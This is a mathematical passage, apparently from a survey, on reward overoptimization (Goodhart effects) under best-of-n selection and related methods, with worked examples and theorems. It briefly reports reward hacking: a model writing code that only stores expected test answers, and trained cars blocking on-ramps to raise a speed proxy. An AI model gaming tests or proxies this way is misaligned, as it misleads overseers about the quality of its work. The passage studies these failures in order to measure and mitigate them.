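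Gui and colleagues note that even if the curve for each prompt has a single peak, the average over prompts can have several turning points. Dividing the counterexample between two prompts shows how this happens. On one prompt, the good outputs lie between quantiles 0.5 and 0.9, so the best-of-n curve has a single peak. On the other, they lie above quantile 0.999, so best-of-n improves with every draw. The average is half of the B(n) in the table, so it has the same maximum at n = 3 and minimum at n = 45. A developer who chooses one n for all prompts therefore needs the averaged curve to have a single peak.

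### Jointly elliptical rewards

The straight-line relationship in the Gaussian model also holds for a much larger family, the jointly elliptical distributions. U and V are jointly elliptical if the contours of their joint density are concentric ellipses of the same shape. Jointly Gaussian rewards are the best-known example. Another is the bivariate Student's t distribution, which results from multiplying a centred jointly normal pair by a single random factor that is occasionally very large. Its tails are heavy, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution.

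The function m(u) is still linear, which we can show by splitting the true reward as before into V = a + bU + W. Because the variances may be infinite, we choose b from the shape of the ellipses, so that their axes in the plane of U and W are parallel to the coordinate axes. At any given proxy reward, W is then as likely to take a value w as −w. As long as U and V have finite means, W therefore averages zero, and m(u) = a + bu. If b is positive, every increase in the expected proxy reward brings a proportional increase in expected true reward, as in the Gaussian case.

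The remainder W no longer has to be independent of U. Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the standard deviation of W at a proxy reward of 10 (in the distribution's standard units) is almost six times its value at zero. True rewards scatter more widely as the proxy reward rises, but they scatter equally above and below the line, so their average keeps rising. Heavy tails alone therefore do not cause a decline. This pair avoids one because outputs with extreme errors also tend to have extreme true rewards, whereas heavy-tailed error that is independent of the true reward can cause a decline.

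The condition applies narrowly, because jointly elliptical rewards must have the same distribution up to location and scale. For example, no continuous proxy can be jointly elliptical with a true reward that takes only two values, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers.

### Independent log-concave error

Under a different condition, m never falls whatever the distribution of the true reward V, provided the averages exist. The condition is that U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V and has a log-concave density, meaning that f, the logarithm of the density, is a concave function. The normal, logistic, uniform and Laplace distributions all have log-concave densities.

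The proof compares outputs at two proxy rewards, u and u + d. By Bayes' rule, among outputs with proxy reward u, a true reward v has a weight equal to its density in the pool multiplied by the density of the error u − v. Moving from u to u + d multiplies that weight by

exp[f(u + d − v) − f(u − v)].

Because f is concave, its increase over a step of length d gets smaller as the starting point moves right. Here the starting point is u − v, which moves left as v grows, so the multiplier is larger for higher true rewards. Raising the proxy reward therefore shifts weight towards higher values of V, and the average true reward cannot fall.

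When the error is normal, the slope of m at each proxy reward equals the variance of the true rewards found there divided by the variance of the error, a formula Gui and colleagues also derive. In the earlier worked example, with ρ = 0.5 and an error variance of 3, the true rewards at any proxy reward have variance 0.75, so the slope is 1/4, as before. If V is not normal, the slope varies with the proxy reward but is never negative.

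#### The converse

Gui and colleagues also prove that no weaker condition on independent error will do. Suppose V takes only two values, a low one and a high one a distance d above it. At a proxy reward u, let x be the error that an output with the high true reward must have. An output with the low true reward must have the error x + d. The odds that an output has the high value are the odds in the pool multiplied by exp[f(x) − f(x + d)]. If these odds never fall as x grows, for any d, then f(x + d) − f(x) never increases. Comparing a step that starts at x with one that starts at x + d gives

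f(x + d) ≥ ½[f(x) + f(x + 2d)],

which makes f concave. So for every error density that is not log-concave, there is a two-valued true reward whose conditional mean curve falls somewhere.

But a fall in m need not make best-of-n decline. Let V be standard normal and let the error be +2 or −2 with equal probability. (Spreading each value over a tiny interval would give the error a density and barely change the results.) Then m(u) = u − 2 tanh(2u), which falls from 1.07 at u = −0.66 to −1.07 at u = 0.66. It falls because most outputs with proxy rewards just below zero have true rewards well above average that the error has lowered, while most of those just above zero have true rewards well below average that the error has raised.

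Only 9% of the pool lies in the falling stretch, and the average true reward under best-of-n rises with every draw, reaching 0.29 at n = 2 and 0.43 at n = 3. Under threshold selection on the same pool, the average true reward falls for a while before rising again. It is 0.28 when the top 69% of outputs are kept but only 0.11 when the top half are kept, because that half consists almost entirely of outputs with an error of +2, whose true rewards are close to average. Keeping the top 10% gives 1.40. The curve may therefore not have the same shape if a developer changes the selection method.

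#### Improvement that levels off

True reward can level off without ever falling. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the proxy adds an error with a Laplace density proportional to e^(−|x|). At any proxy reward above 1, the odds that an answer is correct are e times the odds among all answers, or 0.68 to 1. About 40% of the answers at each of these proxy rewards are therefore correct, so best-of-n accuracy approaches 40% as n grows but never exceeds it. With normal error, accuracy would approach 100%, though very slowly.

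Sampling noise can make such a plateau look like a peak. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n for n up to 512 with uniformly distributed true rewards and six levels of correlation, using 20,000 sets of candidates for each setting. With normal errors, the curve rose throughout at every correlation. With Laplace errors, five of the six curves either levelled off or had their highest point before n = 512, but none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. Since the proof rules out a real peak for these errors, the apparent peaks were sampling noise.

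### Normal marginals are not enough

Developers can examine the distribution of proxy rewards and, given enough labelled data, the distribution of true rewards. Finding that both are normal and that their correlation is positive does not rule out overoptimization. Let U be standard normal, and let V equal U when U lies between −2 and 2, and −U otherwise. Because the normal distribution is symmetric about zero, changing the sign of the extreme values leaves their distribution unchanged, so V is also standard normal. The correlation is

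ρ = E[U²; |U| < 2] − E[U²; |U| ≥ 2] ≈ 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48,

where each term averages U² over the stated range and counts zero elsewhere.

The conditional mean curve rises with the proxy only between u = −2 and u = 2, where it equals u. Outside that range it equals −u, so it falls as u increases. It also drops from 2 to −2 at both u = −2 and u = 2. Only 2.3% of the pool lies above u = 2, but best-of-n soon selects from that region as n increases.

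| n | True reward of the winner | Prediction under joint normality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| 100 | −2.1 | 1.2 |

The expected true reward peaks at n = 6. It exceeds the Gaussian prediction up to that point, so a developer who ran a small trial would have no reason to suspect a problem. From about n = 22, the selected sample is worse on average than a random draw.

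U and V are not jointly normal, because joint normality requires every weighted sum of the two to be normal. The sum U + V is exactly zero whenever U lies outside the range from −2 to 2, which happens for 4.6% of outputs, whereas a non-constant normal variable has zero probability of taking any exact value. Detecting this requires measuring both rewards on the same outputs, including outputs near the top of the ranking. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a less artificial case. Proxy scores are normal among correct answers and normal among incorrect ones, but accuracy rises and then falls if the correct answers have a higher mean score and the incorrect ones have a wider spread.

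### What a correlation guarantees by itself

The flipped example produces a large loss despite a correlation of 0.48. The worst-case formula given earlier limits the size of such losses and has a short derivation.

Scale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1, so that V = ρU + W, where W is uncorrelated with U and has variance 1 − ρ². Let L = s/p − 1 be the relative change that selection makes to an output's probability, so that the chi-squared divergence χ² is the pool average of L². For any quantity whose pool average is zero, the average among selected outputs equals the pool average of L times that quantity. Writing g for the average proxy reward of the selected outputs,

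gain in V = ρg + E[LW].

The second term can be negative, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its size to the root mean square of L times the standard deviation of W. Therefore

gain in V ≥ ρg − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ².

The guarantee is a gain proportional to the correlation, minus a penalty that grows with the imperfection of the proxy and with how far selection has moved the distribution. Since W is uncorrelated with U, the part of L proportional to U, which is gU, contributes nothing to E[LW]. That part has mean square g², so χ² − g² can replace χ² in the penalty. This makes the bound exact, since it is attained when W is a negative multiple of L − gU. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives the same formula through a constrained minimization over all true rewards with the given correlation.

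Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, published an earlier bound of this kind, which is equivalent to splitting the proxy instead of the true reward. With U = ρV + W′, the same inequality gives

gain in V ≥ (1/ρ) · (g − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²).

For best-of-n with a normally distributed proxy and ρ = 0.5, the guarantees compare as follows.

| n | Gain under joint normality | Exact worst case | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues |
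|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.77 | −0.42 | −0.50 |
| 100 | 1.25 | −4.4 | −7.1 |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore guarantees an improvement over the pool only up to n = 5. For larger n, a developer also needs to know something about the conditional mean curve. The true reward that produces the worst case is different at each n, so no single proxy produces all the values in the third column. The flipped example's loss of 2.1 at n = 100 is a little less than half the largest loss possible at its correlation.

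#### A correlated proxy in a traffic simulator

Laidlaw and colleagues developed their bound for reinforcement learning, where a system acts repeatedly in an environment. They call a proxy correlated if it correlates positively with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This differs from overoptimization as defined here, because the true reward can peak and fall without dropping below its starting value.

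In one of their experiments, a few self-driving cars regulate mostly human traffic. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes. A policy trained on speed alone made the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,000. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so this behaviour had almost no effect on the correlation under ordinary driving.

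The bound suggests subtracting a penalty, a multiple of √χ², from the proxy reward during training, with a larger multiple for a weaker correlation. χ² compares how often the trained policy and the base policy visit each situation and take each action in it. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths, and the best raised the true reward to about −1,150, roughly halving total commuting time compared with the base policy. Training directly on the true reward gave about −930.

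#### Why the penalty vanishes under joint normality

The penalty in the bound allows for E[LW], the average of W among the selected outputs. When U and V are jointly Gaussian, W is independent of U. If selection also acts only through the proxy, L is a function of U alone, so L and W are independent and E[LW] = 0. The chi-squared divergence can still be very large (about 49 at n = 100), but selection doesn't change the distribution of W. The penalty also disappears for jointly elliptical rewards with finite variances, because W averages zero at every proxy reward.

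## Checking for a mixture of ordinary and exploitative outputs

A proxy can be reliable on nearly all outputs but badly wrong on a few that score very highly, which we call exploits. At the basketball trial, one person in a hundred might wear thick-soled boots, which add to measured height and hinder play. A language model asked for a program may occasionally write one that only stores the expected test answers, so it passes every test but does nothing useful. Even if the true reward rises with the proxy reward among ordinary outputs and also among exploits, it can fall as the proxy reward rises in a pool that contains both.

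### How a change in class weights lowers the curve

Let w(u) be the share of exploits among outputs with proxy reward u. Let m₀(u) and m₁(u) be the average true rewards of ordinary outputs and of exploits at that proxy reward. The conditional mean curve is their weighted average,

m = (1 − w)m₀ + w·m₁,

and its slope is

m′ = [(1 − w)m₀′ + w·m₁′] − w′(m₀ − m₁).

The bracket is the average slope within the classes, which is never negative if each class is well behaved. The last term is the rate at which exploits replace ordinary outputs as u rises, multiplied by the true reward lost in each replacement. The curve falls wherever this term exceeds the bracket.

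Bayes' rule gives the rate of replacement. If f₀ and f₁ are the densities of the proxy reward within the two classes, then

w′ = w(1 − w) · d/du log(f₁/f₀).

The factor w(1 − w) reaches its maximum of 1/4 where an output is equally likely to come from either class.

Suppose both classes are jointly Gaussian with unit variances and the same positive correlation ρ, and that exploits score δ higher on average but have a true reward τ lower. The slope is then

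m′ = ρ − w(1 − w) · δ(τ + ρδ).

Since w equals 1/2 at some proxy reward, the curve falls somewhere if and only if δ(τ + ρδ) > 4ρ. With ρ = 0.5 and τ = 2, a proxy advantage of 0.83 standard deviations is enough. With τ = 0, so that exploits are as good as ordinary outputs on average, the advantage must exceed 2 standard deviations, whatever ρ is. The condition does not depend on the share of exploits in the pool, but a smaller share moves the falling stretch to higher proxy rewards, which best-of-n reaches only at larger n.

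If the true reward only records whether an answer is correct, the two classes can be the correct and the incorrect answers. True reward is then constant within each class, so both curves are flat, the bracket is zero, and only the weights matter. Gui and colleagues show that the odds of a correct answer at proxy reward u equal the odds in the whole pool multiplied by the density of correct answers at u divided by the density of incorrect answers at u. In 6 of the 65 combinations of task and reward model they tested, all on the programming benchmark, correct answers were less common among the top eighth of scores than in the whole pool.

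*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) simulates a similar pool. A safety filter first removes some candidates, and best-of-n then picks the remaining one with the highest learned reward. Safe candidates have a true reward of 0.8, and the few unsafe ones that pass the filter have a true reward of 0.2, but the learned reward occasionally overrates unsafe candidates by a large amount. Unsafe candidates make up 2.3% of selections at n = 1 and 99.96% at n = 8,192, while the average true reward falls from about 0.786 to 0.200. Every output in a class has the same true reward, so no improvement within either class can offset the growing share of unsafe selections.

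### A pool with one exploit in a hundred

For an initial rise, the ordinary outputs must improve with selection. Let 99% of the pool be jointly Gaussian with means of zero, unit variances and ρ = 0.5, and let the other 1% be exploits with a proxy reward of 6 and a true reward of −2. About one ordinary output in a billion scores above 6, so an exploit wins whenever the n draws include one. They include none with probability 0.99ⁿ, in which case the winner is the best of n ordinary outputs. The expected true reward is therefore very nearly

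B(n) = 0.99ⁿ · 0.5M_n − 2(1 − 0.99ⁿ).

| n | Chance of drawing an exploit | True reward if none is drawn | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 9% | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| 45 | 36% | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.25 | −0.81 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1.62 | −2.00 |

The peak is at n = 9, and the value at n = 10 is almost as high. From n = 45 onward, the developer would do better to pick an output at random.

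To see what fixes the peak, write π for the share of exploits and compare n draws with n + 1. If the first n draws contain no exploit, one more draw raises the expected true reward only if

(1 − π) · ρ(M_{n+1} − M_n) > π(2 + ρM_n).

The left side is the expected improvement from another ordinary output, and the right side is the chance of an exploit multiplied by the loss it causes. As n grows, the left side shrinks because each draw adds less to the maximum, and the right side grows because an exploit displaces a better winner. The left side is larger at n = 8 (0.030 versus 0.027) but smaller at n = 9 (0.0266 versus 0.0274).

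The correlation across the whole pool is still 0.32. A developer who put that correlation and the pool's standard deviations into the Gaussian formula would predict an expected true reward of 0.79 at n = 100, but the actual value is −0.81.

The selection method also matters a great deal in this pool. Under best-of-n, an exploit has the same influence whether it scores 6 or 60, but exponential reweighting multiplies the weight of each exploit by e^(6λ). With exponential reweighting, the expected true reward peaks at only 0.04, near λ = 0.25, and is below the pool's average by λ = 0.5. Threshold selection does better than either method, reaching 0.61 when the developer keeps the top 10% of outputs, but keeping only the top 1% leaves only exploits.

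### Changing the share of exploits

| Share of exploits | Correlation across the pool | n at the peak | True reward at the peak | True reward at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.05 | 3 | 0.08 | −2.00 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 9 | 0.51 | −2.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.48 | about 60 | 0.98 | −0.67 |
| 0.01% | 0.50 | about 440 | 1.35 | 1.28 |

Making exploits ten times rarer multiplies the n that gives the highest average true reward by about seven. That average peaks long before a developer would expect to draw one exploit. If 0.1% of outputs are exploits, 60 draws have only a 6% chance of including one, yet drawing more already lowers the average.

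The correlation between proxy and true reward does not reliably predict whether selecting on the proxy will help. It is almost the same when exploits make up 0.1% of the pool as when they make up 0.01%, but at n = 1,000 the first pool gives a heavy loss and the second a large gain. When exploits make up 5% of the pool, the correlation is slightly negative, yet best-of-3 still improves on a random draw. True reward declines from the first extra draw only when exploits exceed about 12% of the pool.

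Gui and colleagues prove a limit on how much rare scoring mistakes can change the expected true reward at a given n. If two proxies agree except on a randomly chosen share π of outputs, and both are applied to the same n draws, they pick the same winner unless the draws include an output on which they disagree. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two expected true rewards therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ. For π = 0.1%, this bound is 0.01 at n = 10 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. Halving π roughly doubles the range of n over which the mistakes have little effect, however severe they are.

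### Five outputs worked out exactly

Wahi gives an example small enough to calculate without any approximation. A model can produce five outputs, and two proxies score them.

| Output | Share of the pool | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

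A random draw has an expected true reward of 0.3085. Proxy A ranks a, b and c correctly but puts the rare outputs d and e above them. For best-of-n, the chance that the winner is a particular output is the share of the pool at or below its score, raised to the power n, minus the same quantity for the next output down. Weighting the true rewards by these chances gives, for proxy A,

B(n) = 0.1 + 0.3(0.995)ⁿ + 0.5(0.96)ⁿ − 0.4(0.8)ⁿ − 0.5(0.5)ⁿ.

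The curve rises because the two negative terms shrink quickly as selection stops returning a and b. The positive terms shrink slowly, as d and then e displace c. The curve peaks at 0.680 when n = 8, drops below the value of a random draw at n = 87, and approaches 0.100. The correlation between proxy A and the true reward is 0.93 because the outputs it scores incorrectly make up only 4% of the pool.

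Proxy B makes its worst mistake on the most common output, a. Best-of-2 already lowers the expected true reward to 0.18, and best-of-4 lowers it to 0.05. The correlation is −0.43, so measuring it over the whole pool would reveal the problem. Overrating outputs therefore causes overoptimization when those outputs are rare, but an immediate decline when they are common.

Wahi finds that under exponential reweighting with proxy A, true reward peaks at about 0.666 and falls to 0.398 at λ = 20. He also tries a restricted reweighting, meant to resemble prompt editing, which can shift probability only along one fixed feature and by a limited amount. With proxy A, the restricted version ends at a true reward of 0.603 because it cannot concentrate probability on output e. With proxy B, it reaches 0.042, so the restriction does not protect against an error on a common output.

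### Reversing the proxy among the best outputs

In the synthetic experiment by Khalaf and colleagues mentioned earlier, the true reward rose and then fell on text from a real language model. Pythia, a small open model, generated the 60,000 answers. All were summaries of one Reddit post, in which a 23-year-old asks for dating advice, so their scores were comparable. A reward model trained on human preferences between summaries supplied the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues reversed the proxy among the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of summaries, so that the better of any two summaries in that group got the lower proxy score.

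As n rose to 1,000, the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward peaked and fell. Khalaf and colleagues plotted the true reward as the chance that the selected summary beat a randomly chosen one by at least 10%. The experiment shows that a defect confined to a small top group is enough to cause overoptimization, but they introduced the defect themselves, so it gives no evidence of how often real reward models have one.

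The defect is also milder than in the earlier examples. The summary with the highest proxy reward is the worst in the reversed group, but it is still better than at least 80% of the pool. Strong selection therefore loses only part of its gain, whereas with exploits whose true reward is −2 it ends up worse than a random draw.

Khalaf and colleagues tested a remedy called soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n candidates at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. With only the top 5% reversed, a well-tuned version gave about 10% more expected true reward than ordinary best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards. They first converted the scores to ranks, which limits the influence of extreme scores. On raw scores, soft best-of-n approaches exponential reweighting as n grows, and in the pool with 1% exploits, that method's expected true reward never rose above 0.04.

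Evidence from robot control is less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It finds that as n grows, the selected movements increasingly have over-optimistic scores. The study tested four degrees of softening at n = 75, on 60 cases with ten repetitions each. No setting was best on both performance measures under every type of scoring error, and the study describes the benefit as modest.

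### When a higher-scoring class is harmless

Many pools contain distinct classes without any risk of a decline. If the class that becomes more common at high proxy rewards is also the better class at those rewards, the change in weights adds to the slope of m. For example, a reward model that gives high scores to answers with worked steps does no harm if those answers are better than others with the same score.

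The comparison has to be made at equal proxy scores, because a class of outputs can be better than the ordinary average and still cause overoptimization. Suppose we add a class with a share of 0.1%, a proxy reward of 6 and a true reward of +1 to the jointly Gaussian pool. These outputs are one standard deviation better than the ordinary average of zero, so they improve the result at small n. But once n passes about 28, the best ordinary output has an expected true reward above 1, and replacing it with an output from the special class makes the result worse. The expected true reward rises to about 1.33 near n = 340 and then falls back towards 1. A developer who only checked that the special class was better than average would miss this decline.

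Classes of outputs may also have the same average score but errors of different sizes. This is one way error can grow on unusual outputs.

### Differences between prompts

Prompts also divide a pool into classes, and the effect depends on whether selection takes place within each prompt. If it does, and each prompt's answers are jointly Gaussian, the average true reward cannot switch between rising and falling as n grows, because each prompt's gain or loss is proportional to the same M_n. For example, if σ_V = 1 and ρ is 0.6 for three quarters of the prompts and −0.2 for the rest, the average gain is 0.4M_n. At n = 100, the average gain is 1.0, but a quarter of the prompts each lose 0.5.

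Without that common factor, prompts whose separate curves only rise or only fall can have an average that rises and then falls. Suppose a developer keeps generating programs until one passes a set of unit tests. On the easy half of the problems, 50% of attempts are correct and no wrong program passes. On the hard half, no attempt is correct, but 10% pass anyway. If a correct program counts as 1, a wrong program that passes as −1, and no passing program as 0, the average value is 0.20 with one attempt allowed, 0.30 with three and 0.06 with twenty. The easy problems yield nearly all their gains in the first few attempts, while the losses on the hard problems build up slowly.

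*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a similar early peak on real programming problems. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was three or fewer. When the penalty for a wrong program that passed the tests was ten times the reward for a correct one, the best number was zero for almost all the models tested.

Selecting across pooled prompts is riskier still because it can change the mix of prompts, as a single cut-off does. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) describes the same problem for exponential reweighting. Reweighting all answers together multiplies each prompt's share by that prompt's average of e^(λU), so prompts with high-scoring answers make up more of the selection. Reweighting within each prompt leaves the shares unchanged, so the two procedures agree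 only if that average is the same for every prompt.

For example, suppose the answers to every prompt are jointly Gaussian with unit variances and ρ = 0.5, but 1% of the answers in the pool come from prompts whose answers score 3 higher and have a true reward 2 lower. Reweighting within prompts raises the expected true reward by 0.5λ without limit. If the whole pool is reweighted instead, the expected true reward peaks at 0.20 at about λ = 0.75. At λ = 2 it is −0.61, compared with 0.98 for reweighting within prompts, because four fifths of the selected answers come from the overrated prompts. A developer who builds a training set from the highest-scoring answers across all prompts faces this risk even if the proxy works well on each prompt. Keeping the same fraction of answers to each prompt avoids it.

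## Checking for error that grows on unusual outputs

A class of outputs can cause overoptimization without scoring higher on average if the proxy is less accurate on it. Suppose the coach's assistant measures 99 of every 100 candidates against a wall and guesses the height of the other one from across the hall. The guesses are right on average and have nothing to do with ability. The tallest height on the list is still likely to be a bad guess, because guessing sometimes produces heights that careful measurement almost never does.

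Reward models have a similar weakness because developers train them mostly on typical outputs, which hardly constrain the scores of unusual ones. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found that neural reward models give spurious high rewards outside their training data. In the simplest model of this weakness, the error is independent of the true reward, and only the error's variance depends on how unfamiliar the output is.

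### Two levels of error

If the true reward V is standard normal and the error is normal with variance s², the conditional mean curve is a straight line with slope 1/(1 + s²). An error with standard deviation 0.5 gives a slope of 0.8, so each extra point of proxy reward predicts 0.8 extra points of true reward. A standard deviation of 5 gives a slope of 1/26, or about 0.04, so the proxy reward is almost useless for predicting V.

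Now let 99% of the pool be familiar outputs with the small error and 1% unfamiliar outputs with the large one. Write w for the share of unfamiliar outputs at proxy reward u. Then

m(u) = (1 − w) · 0.8u + w · u/26,

and Bayes' rule gives the odds of an unfamiliar output as

w/(1 − w) = 0.0022 · e^(0.38u²).

The exponent is positive because the proxy rewards of unfamiliar outputs have a standard deviation of 5.1, against 1.1 for familiar ones.

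| Proxy reward u | Share of unfamiliar outputs | Average true reward m(u) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1% | 1.58 |
| 3.3 | 12% | 2.33 |
| 4 | 49% | 1.69 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.31 |
| 5.7 | 99.8% | 0.23 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 0.38 |

The curve peaks near u = 3.3, has fallen by nine tenths at u = 5.7, and then rises again with a slope of 1/26. The proxy and true rewards both have mean zero in each class, so the fall comes entirely from the difference in variance.

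Best-of-n shows the same pattern. The correlation across the pool is 0.82, and the last column gives the Gaussian formula's prediction based on that correlation.

| n | Winners that are unfamiliar | Expected true reward | Gaussian prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.26 |
| 65 | 18% | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 300 | 55% | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0.57 | 2.65 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.49 | 3.15 |

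The expected true reward peaks at about n = 65 and falls to its lowest point, about 0.40, near n = 2,500. It then climbs, but regaining the peak would take more than 10²⁰ draws, so the loss is permanent in practice. Threshold selection has the same problem. The average true reward drops from 1.90 to 0.34 when the threshold is tightened from the top 2% of outputs to the top 0.1%.

Exponential reweighting, by contrast, never lowers true reward if V and X are independent. Because U = V + X, the weight e^(λU) is the product of e^(λV) and e^(λX). The second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the gain in true reward here is exactly λ, whatever the mixture of errors. But this gain requires a large divergence from the original distribution. Best-of-65 gains 1.77 at a divergence of about 3.2 nats, while reweighting gains only about 0.6 at the same divergence, because most of that divergence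 comes from selecting larger errors.

### Errors with no largest variance

In the two-variance pool, the curve recovers because even the noisiest outputs have normal errors, whose tails thin out very fast. The same holds for any finite number of variances. At high enough scores, only the noisiest class remains, and within it a higher score again predicts a higher true reward.

If the variance has no upper limit, each noisy class can give way to a noisier one as the score rises, and the recovery may never come. Student's t distribution is an example. An error with ν degrees of freedom is a normal error whose variance is itself random, equal to ν divided by a chi-squared variable with ν degrees of freedom. That variance is occasionally enormous, which produces heavy tails. (In the jointly elliptical case, the random factor also scaled the true reward, which kept the conditional mean curve straight.)

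### The theorem of Kwa and Thomas

Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas posted a general result of this kind in 2023, with a proof in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. It later appeared, with further results, in a paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Let U = V + X with V and X independent, and suppose that

- V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, meaning that for two independent draws, P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows;
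- the upper tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a linear factor, so that tᵖ · P(V > t)/P(X > t) approaches 0 for some p > 1.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] approaches E[V] as t grows. Selecting hard enough on the proxy achieves no more than picking at random.

The second condition is that when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them almost always makes up nearly all of it. Power laws, log-normal distributions and tails that fall like e^(−xᵃ), where 0 < a < 1, all satisfy it. A normal true reward with Student-t error meets all three conditions.

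The proof starts from the density of V among the selected outputs, which at each value v is proportional to the overall density of V times P(X > t − v). It then splits the possible values of V using a function h(t) that grows slowly but without limit.

- For V below −h(t), the pool has few such outputs, and they need an even larger error than the others to pass the cut-off.
- For V between −h(t) and h(t), the tail of X is so flat around t that P(X > t − v) is nearly the same for every v. Selection leaves the distribution of V in this range almost unchanged.
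- For V between h(t) and t − h(t), both V and X must be fairly large at once, which is much less likely than a single extreme error.
- For V above t − h(t), the true reward is itself extreme. Such outputs could raise the average a great deal, since V is of order t, but the third condition makes them rare enough that their contribution vanishes.

Almost all the selected outputs therefore come from the range where selection has no effect on V. If the true reward has the heavier tail by the same margin, the same argument applies with V and X swapped, and almost all of a high score comes from the true reward.

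Kwa and colleagues call a return to the average "catastrophic Goodhart", but when the error is independent of V, threshold selection never gives a lower average V than a random draw. An output with error x passes the cut-off t only if V ≥ t − x, and conditioning on a lower limit for V cannot reduce its average, whatever x is. The same holds for best-of-n, because it is a weighted average of threshold selections with different cut-offs.

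El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also trace the outcome to the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They study the correlation between goal and measure as optimization proceeds, so optimization can be harmful in their sense without giving a result worse than random, because a curve that falls towards the pool's average from above already has a negative slope.

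#### The version with a KL penalty

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they often penalize its KL divergence from the original model, hoping to keep it to outputs where the proxy is reliable. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty does not rule out a useless result if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. For any target proxy reward and any positive limit on the divergence, some policy reaches the target within the limit, yet its true reward may be no higher than the original model's.

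The construction raises the probability of a proxy reward above t to c/t and keeps relative probabilities the same among outputs above t and among those below it. The average proxy reward rises by at least about c, while the divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)). This bound approaches zero as t grows because, under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t. For example, if proxy rewards follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a policy that scores above 10,000 once in a thousand answers has an average proxy reward of about 15 and a divergence of only 0.02 nats.

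This result shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training, which could still allow real improvement. Best-of-n cannot reach these policies with so little divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that if the tail of the proxy falls at least as fast as e^(−xᶿ) for some positive θ, the proxy reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. This bound limits how extreme the winning score becomes, but the true reward can still return to the average, since the theorem of Kwa and Thomas covers errors with θ below 1.

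### Three regimes for bounded true rewards

Gui and colleagues analyzed the highest-scoring outputs when the true reward V is bounded and the error is independent of it. They compare different ways to divide one very high score between true reward and error. If the output has one more unit of true reward, it needs one less unit of error to reach the same score. The resulting gain in log-likelihood is the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls.

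| Error distribution | Price of a further unit at a large error x | Average true reward at the top of the ranking | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance σ² | x/σ², which grows without limit | The maximum possible | Keeps improving |
| Laplace, scale b | 1/b, which is constant | Above the pool's average but below the maximum | Levels off |
| Student's t, ν degrees of freedom | About (ν + 1)/x, which shrinks to zero | The pool's average | Rises, then returns to the average |

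With normal error, an enormous error is so improbable that only the highest true reward can credibly explain an extreme score. With Laplace error, all very high scores are equally informative, as in the earlier example where accuracy levelled off at 40%. With Student-t error, an extreme error is almost as probable as one a few units smaller, so an extreme score no longer distinguishes good outputs from bad ones.

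The regimes describe only the limit. A pool with a bounded true reward and two levels of normal error belongs in the first row, but its true reward can still drop sharply before reaching the limit. The limit is also sensitive to very rare errors. Gui and colleagues prove that if any fixed share of the outputs has Student-t error and the rest have normal error, the proxy belongs in the last row. Making that share smaller delays the fall in true reward but doesn't prevent it.

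#### What the simulations found

The simulations by Gui and colleagues described earlier, which covered six correlations from 0.5 to 0.95 and n up to 512, also included Student-t errors. With 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom, true reward rose and then fell at all six correlations. With 10, the results were borderline, and with 30, true reward was still rising at n = 512.

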